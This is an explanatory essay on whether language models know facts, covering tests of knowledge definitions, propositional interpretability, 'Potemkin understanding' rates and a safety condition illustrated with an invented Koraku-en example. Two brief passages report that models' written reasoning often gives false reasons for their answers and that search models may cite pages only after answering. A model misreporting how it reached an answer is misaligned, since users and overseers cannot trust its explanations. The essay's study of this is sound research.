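Fierro and colleagues also proposed ways to test their definitions of knowledge, and tried some of them on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. They tested whether it knew that platypuses are mammals. Its answers were that they are, and that they have hair or fur. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Because of this contradiction, it failed the true-belief test, which doesn't allow any. It passed the test of predictive success, because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs gives the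 right answer about nearly every mammal.

Whether this is a failure is debatable. Many zoologists would also answer "no" to "Do mammals lay eggs?", meaning that mammals generally don't, and then mention the exceptions. A better test would be to point out the apparent contradiction and see whether the model could resolve it.

For justified true belief, Fierro and colleagues asked the model to explain its answer step by step. The model passed because its explanation was correct. For intellectual virtue, they suggest tracing an answer to the training text behind it and using a probe to check whether the model distinguishes reliable text from unreliable text. They advise against the "knowledge bank" account. With the same answers, the model met two definitions of knowing that platypuses are mammals but not a third.

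### Reading beliefs from inside the model

A model could have active features for both "platypus" and "mammal" while denying that a platypus is a mammal. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) therefore wants researchers to look for propositional attitudes as well as concepts. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a complete proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log lists its goal of winning and its judgment, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square will achieve that goal.

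Researchers can already recover a few kinds of proposition from a model's activity. Jiahai Feng and colleagues gave a model text about people and the countries they lived in. One probe identified the names in the model's activity, another identified the countries, and a third matched each person to a country, producing propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This method works only for the kinds of proposition that researchers have prepared for. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody was looking for, but they don't usually show how the model combines them into a proposition. A model's written reasoning does state complete propositions, but it often gives false reasons for the model's answer. This also weakens Fierro and colleagues' test of justification, since a correct explanation may have had nothing to do with the answer.

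A log of current activity would also leave out most of what a system believes. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep, and a model's equivalent of that belief would be stored in its weights. An empty log would therefore not show that the model was ignorant.

Chalmers also treats a consistent answer as evidence that the model believes it, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the answer changes with the prompt, the model seems to have no stable belief, much like people in the state the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". Chalmers defines attitudes broadly enough for a thermostat to have them, so a thought log could show what a system represents without showing that it has a mind.

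### Defining a concept and applying it

Teachers assume that a student who can define a haiku understands what one is. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption may fail for models, because they may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. They call a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. A model has Potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised the mistake when asked.

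The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly. The models had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. These are the "Potemkin rates", where a higher number is worse:

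| Model | Deciding | Writing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The rates for writing and editing are the shares of attempts that failed. The rate for deciding is twice the share of wrong answers, so that random guessing scores 1. The models therefore misjudged slightly more than a quarter of the examples.

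*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that this doubling makes the results look worse. The post halves all three rates to correct for it, but Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the rate for deciding. Its better objection is that the researchers did not give people the same tasks. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but these examples can't replace testing people.

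A stricter keystone required a model to judge several examples correctly as well as give the definition. Models that passed it were only modestly better at getting ten further questions right. However, that is a demanding standard, since someone who is right 90% of the time would get all ten right on only about 35% of attempts.

In another test, each model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it was an example. On a scale where 1 is no better than chance, inconsistency ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, a reasoning model, to 0.64 for GPT-4o. A consistent misunderstanding of the concept therefore does not explain all of GPT-4o's mistakes.

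But o3-mini did badly when it had to write questions, answer them and then grade its own answers. Its rate on this test was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for all nine models. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if their great-grandfathers were brothers, and then rejected its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues regard these rates as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also accept its own wrong answers. Yet a momentary slip raises the rates just as a misunderstood concept does.

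All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested newer models on definitions, including some that were deliberately false. GPT-5.2 detected about 96% of the false ones with or without extended reasoning. Its explanations were almost always correct with extended reasoning, but without it some were wrong even though the verdict was right. This suggests that newer models can recognise bad definitions very well, but it doesn't show whether they can apply good ones.

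### Would a different question have changed the answer?

The safety condition is meant to rule out lucky true beliefs. In one common form, someone knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong when forming the belief the same way. Henry, who happened to look at the one real barn among the façades, fails this condition because he could easily have looked at a fake one. Jacomy and Borra apply a similar idea to language models and argue that a model shows knowledge only when one can rule out luck.

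Take the claim that the Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama, a city in western Japan. The garden is not going to move, so the nearby cases are ones in which someone asks about it differently. Tokyo has a garden with a similar name, Koishikawa Korakuen, which makes "Tokyo" a realistic mistake. Suppose two models answer questions from users who have made clear that they mean the famous garden next to Okayama's castle, but without naming the city. All the numbers here are invented:

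| How the user asks | Share of users | Both models: "Okayama" | Model A: "Tokyo" | Model B: "Tokyo" | Model B: declines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plain question | 50% | 99% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| The same question, with "Korakuen" as one word | 30% | 70% | 30% | 1% | 29% |
| As part of a request to plan a trip | 20% | 40% | 60% | 1% | 59% |

Model A's overall risk of error is

(0.5 × 0.01) + (0.3 × 0.30) + (0.2 × 0.60) = 0.215

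or 21.5%, while Model B's is 1%. Both models give the right answer equally often, 78.5% of the time. A test that only counted correct answers would rate them the same, but Model B's answers are much safer, because it mostly declines when Model A would be wrong.

Suppose a user asks Model A the plain question and it answers "Okayama". Whether this answer is safe depends on which cases count as nearby. The risk of error is 1% if they include only other plain questions and 21.5% if they include all three kinds. This is Goldman's problem of how broadly to describe a process. Looking inside the model could settle it. If a plain question and a trip request activate the same link between the garden and a city, the failures on trip requests count toward the plain answer's risk of error. If they use separate mechanisms, the plain answer may be safe even though the model is unreliable elsewhere. People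 can have uneven recall too. For example, someone may be able to type a PIN correctly but not say it aloud.

Real models have this problem too. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) warns that scores on reasoning tests can vary significantly with the wording and the tools available. Consistent answers can also be wrong. In Jacomy and Borra's test of birth dates, the small model Falcon 7B gave consistent dates for 20 people across all 32 wordings of the question, but only one of those dates was right. Testing only one fact is also a mistake, because a model that answered "Okayama" to every question about a Japanese garden would always be right about Koraku-en. The nearby cases should therefore include questions about other gardens.

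### Five ways of having one fact

The table below gives estimates of what five things or people would typically have in the case of Koraku-en, based on what each can generally do. Nobody has run all these tests on this fact.

| | Stored | Recalled | Applied to new questions | Perceptually based | Sourced | Confidence-tracking | Correctable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidebook | Yes | No | No | No | Sometimes | No | In a new edition |
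| Text-only model | Yes | Usually | Usually | No | Rarely | Partly | For one conversation, or by retraining |
| Model with search | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Usually | Partly | Often |
| Person who read the guidebook | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Partly | Yes |
| Resident of Okayama | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes |

The guidebook stores the fact but can't retrieve or use it, so it doesn't have even thin knowledge. The text-only model must recall the fact from its weights, and whether it succeeds may depend on how the question is worded. The model with search may have the fact in its weights, on a web page it can find, or both. If the fact is only on the web page, the model hasn't stored it, but the product as a whole can still produce it.

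Applying the fact means combining it with others. Mancoridis and colleagues don't count a single fact as a concept, because it contains no general rule, but one can still test whether someone can use it, for example by asking whether Koraku-en is nearer to Osaka or Sapporo. A current model can very probably answer that it is Osaka, though someone who has read one page about the garden and knows little else about Japan may not be able to. Goddu and colleagues, who regard language models as tools, would say that the user applies the fact with the model's help.

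Only the resident has any perceptual basis for the claim, and it is only partial. The resident can see the garden and walk to it from the station, but had to learn the names of the garden and of Okayama from other people, signs and maps. A model that accepts images might recognise a photograph of the garden, but it would still have learned from captions or other text which city the garden is in.

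The reader may or may not remember that the information came from the guidebook. The resident can point to a sign at the station but probably can't remember first learning the city's name. A text-only model can name a source, but it has no record of learning the fact there. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that more reasoning made the model's references easier to verify. A model with search can cite a page it has found, but it may have answered from its weights and only then looked for a page that supports its answer.

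One right answer about Koraku-en can't show whether confidence tracks accuracy, so the entries in that column describe the person or system in general. The models and the reader are marked only "partly" because a familiar name can make any of them overconfident.

Suppose the guidebook had misprinted the garden's city as Kobe. A reader who went there would not find it, would ask somebody and would remember the right city afterwards. If a text-only model had learned the same mistake, a user's correction would last only one conversation. A model with search could find pages that give the right city, but it would also need the corrective control to act on them.

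Most people would say that the reader of the real guidebook, which has no misprint, knows that Koraku-en is in Okayama, even though the reader has never seen the garden, may have forgotten the source, may be poorly calibrated and may not know whether the garden is nearer to Osaka or to Sapporo. To be consistent, anyone who denies that a text-only model knows the fact because it has never seen the garden or can't remember its source should also deny that the reader knows it. In this table, the reader's clearest advantage over the model is that the reader retains corrections. A critic could also appeal to conditions outside the table, such as having beliefs or having something at stake, but would need to show that the reader meets them and that knowing where a garden is depends on them.
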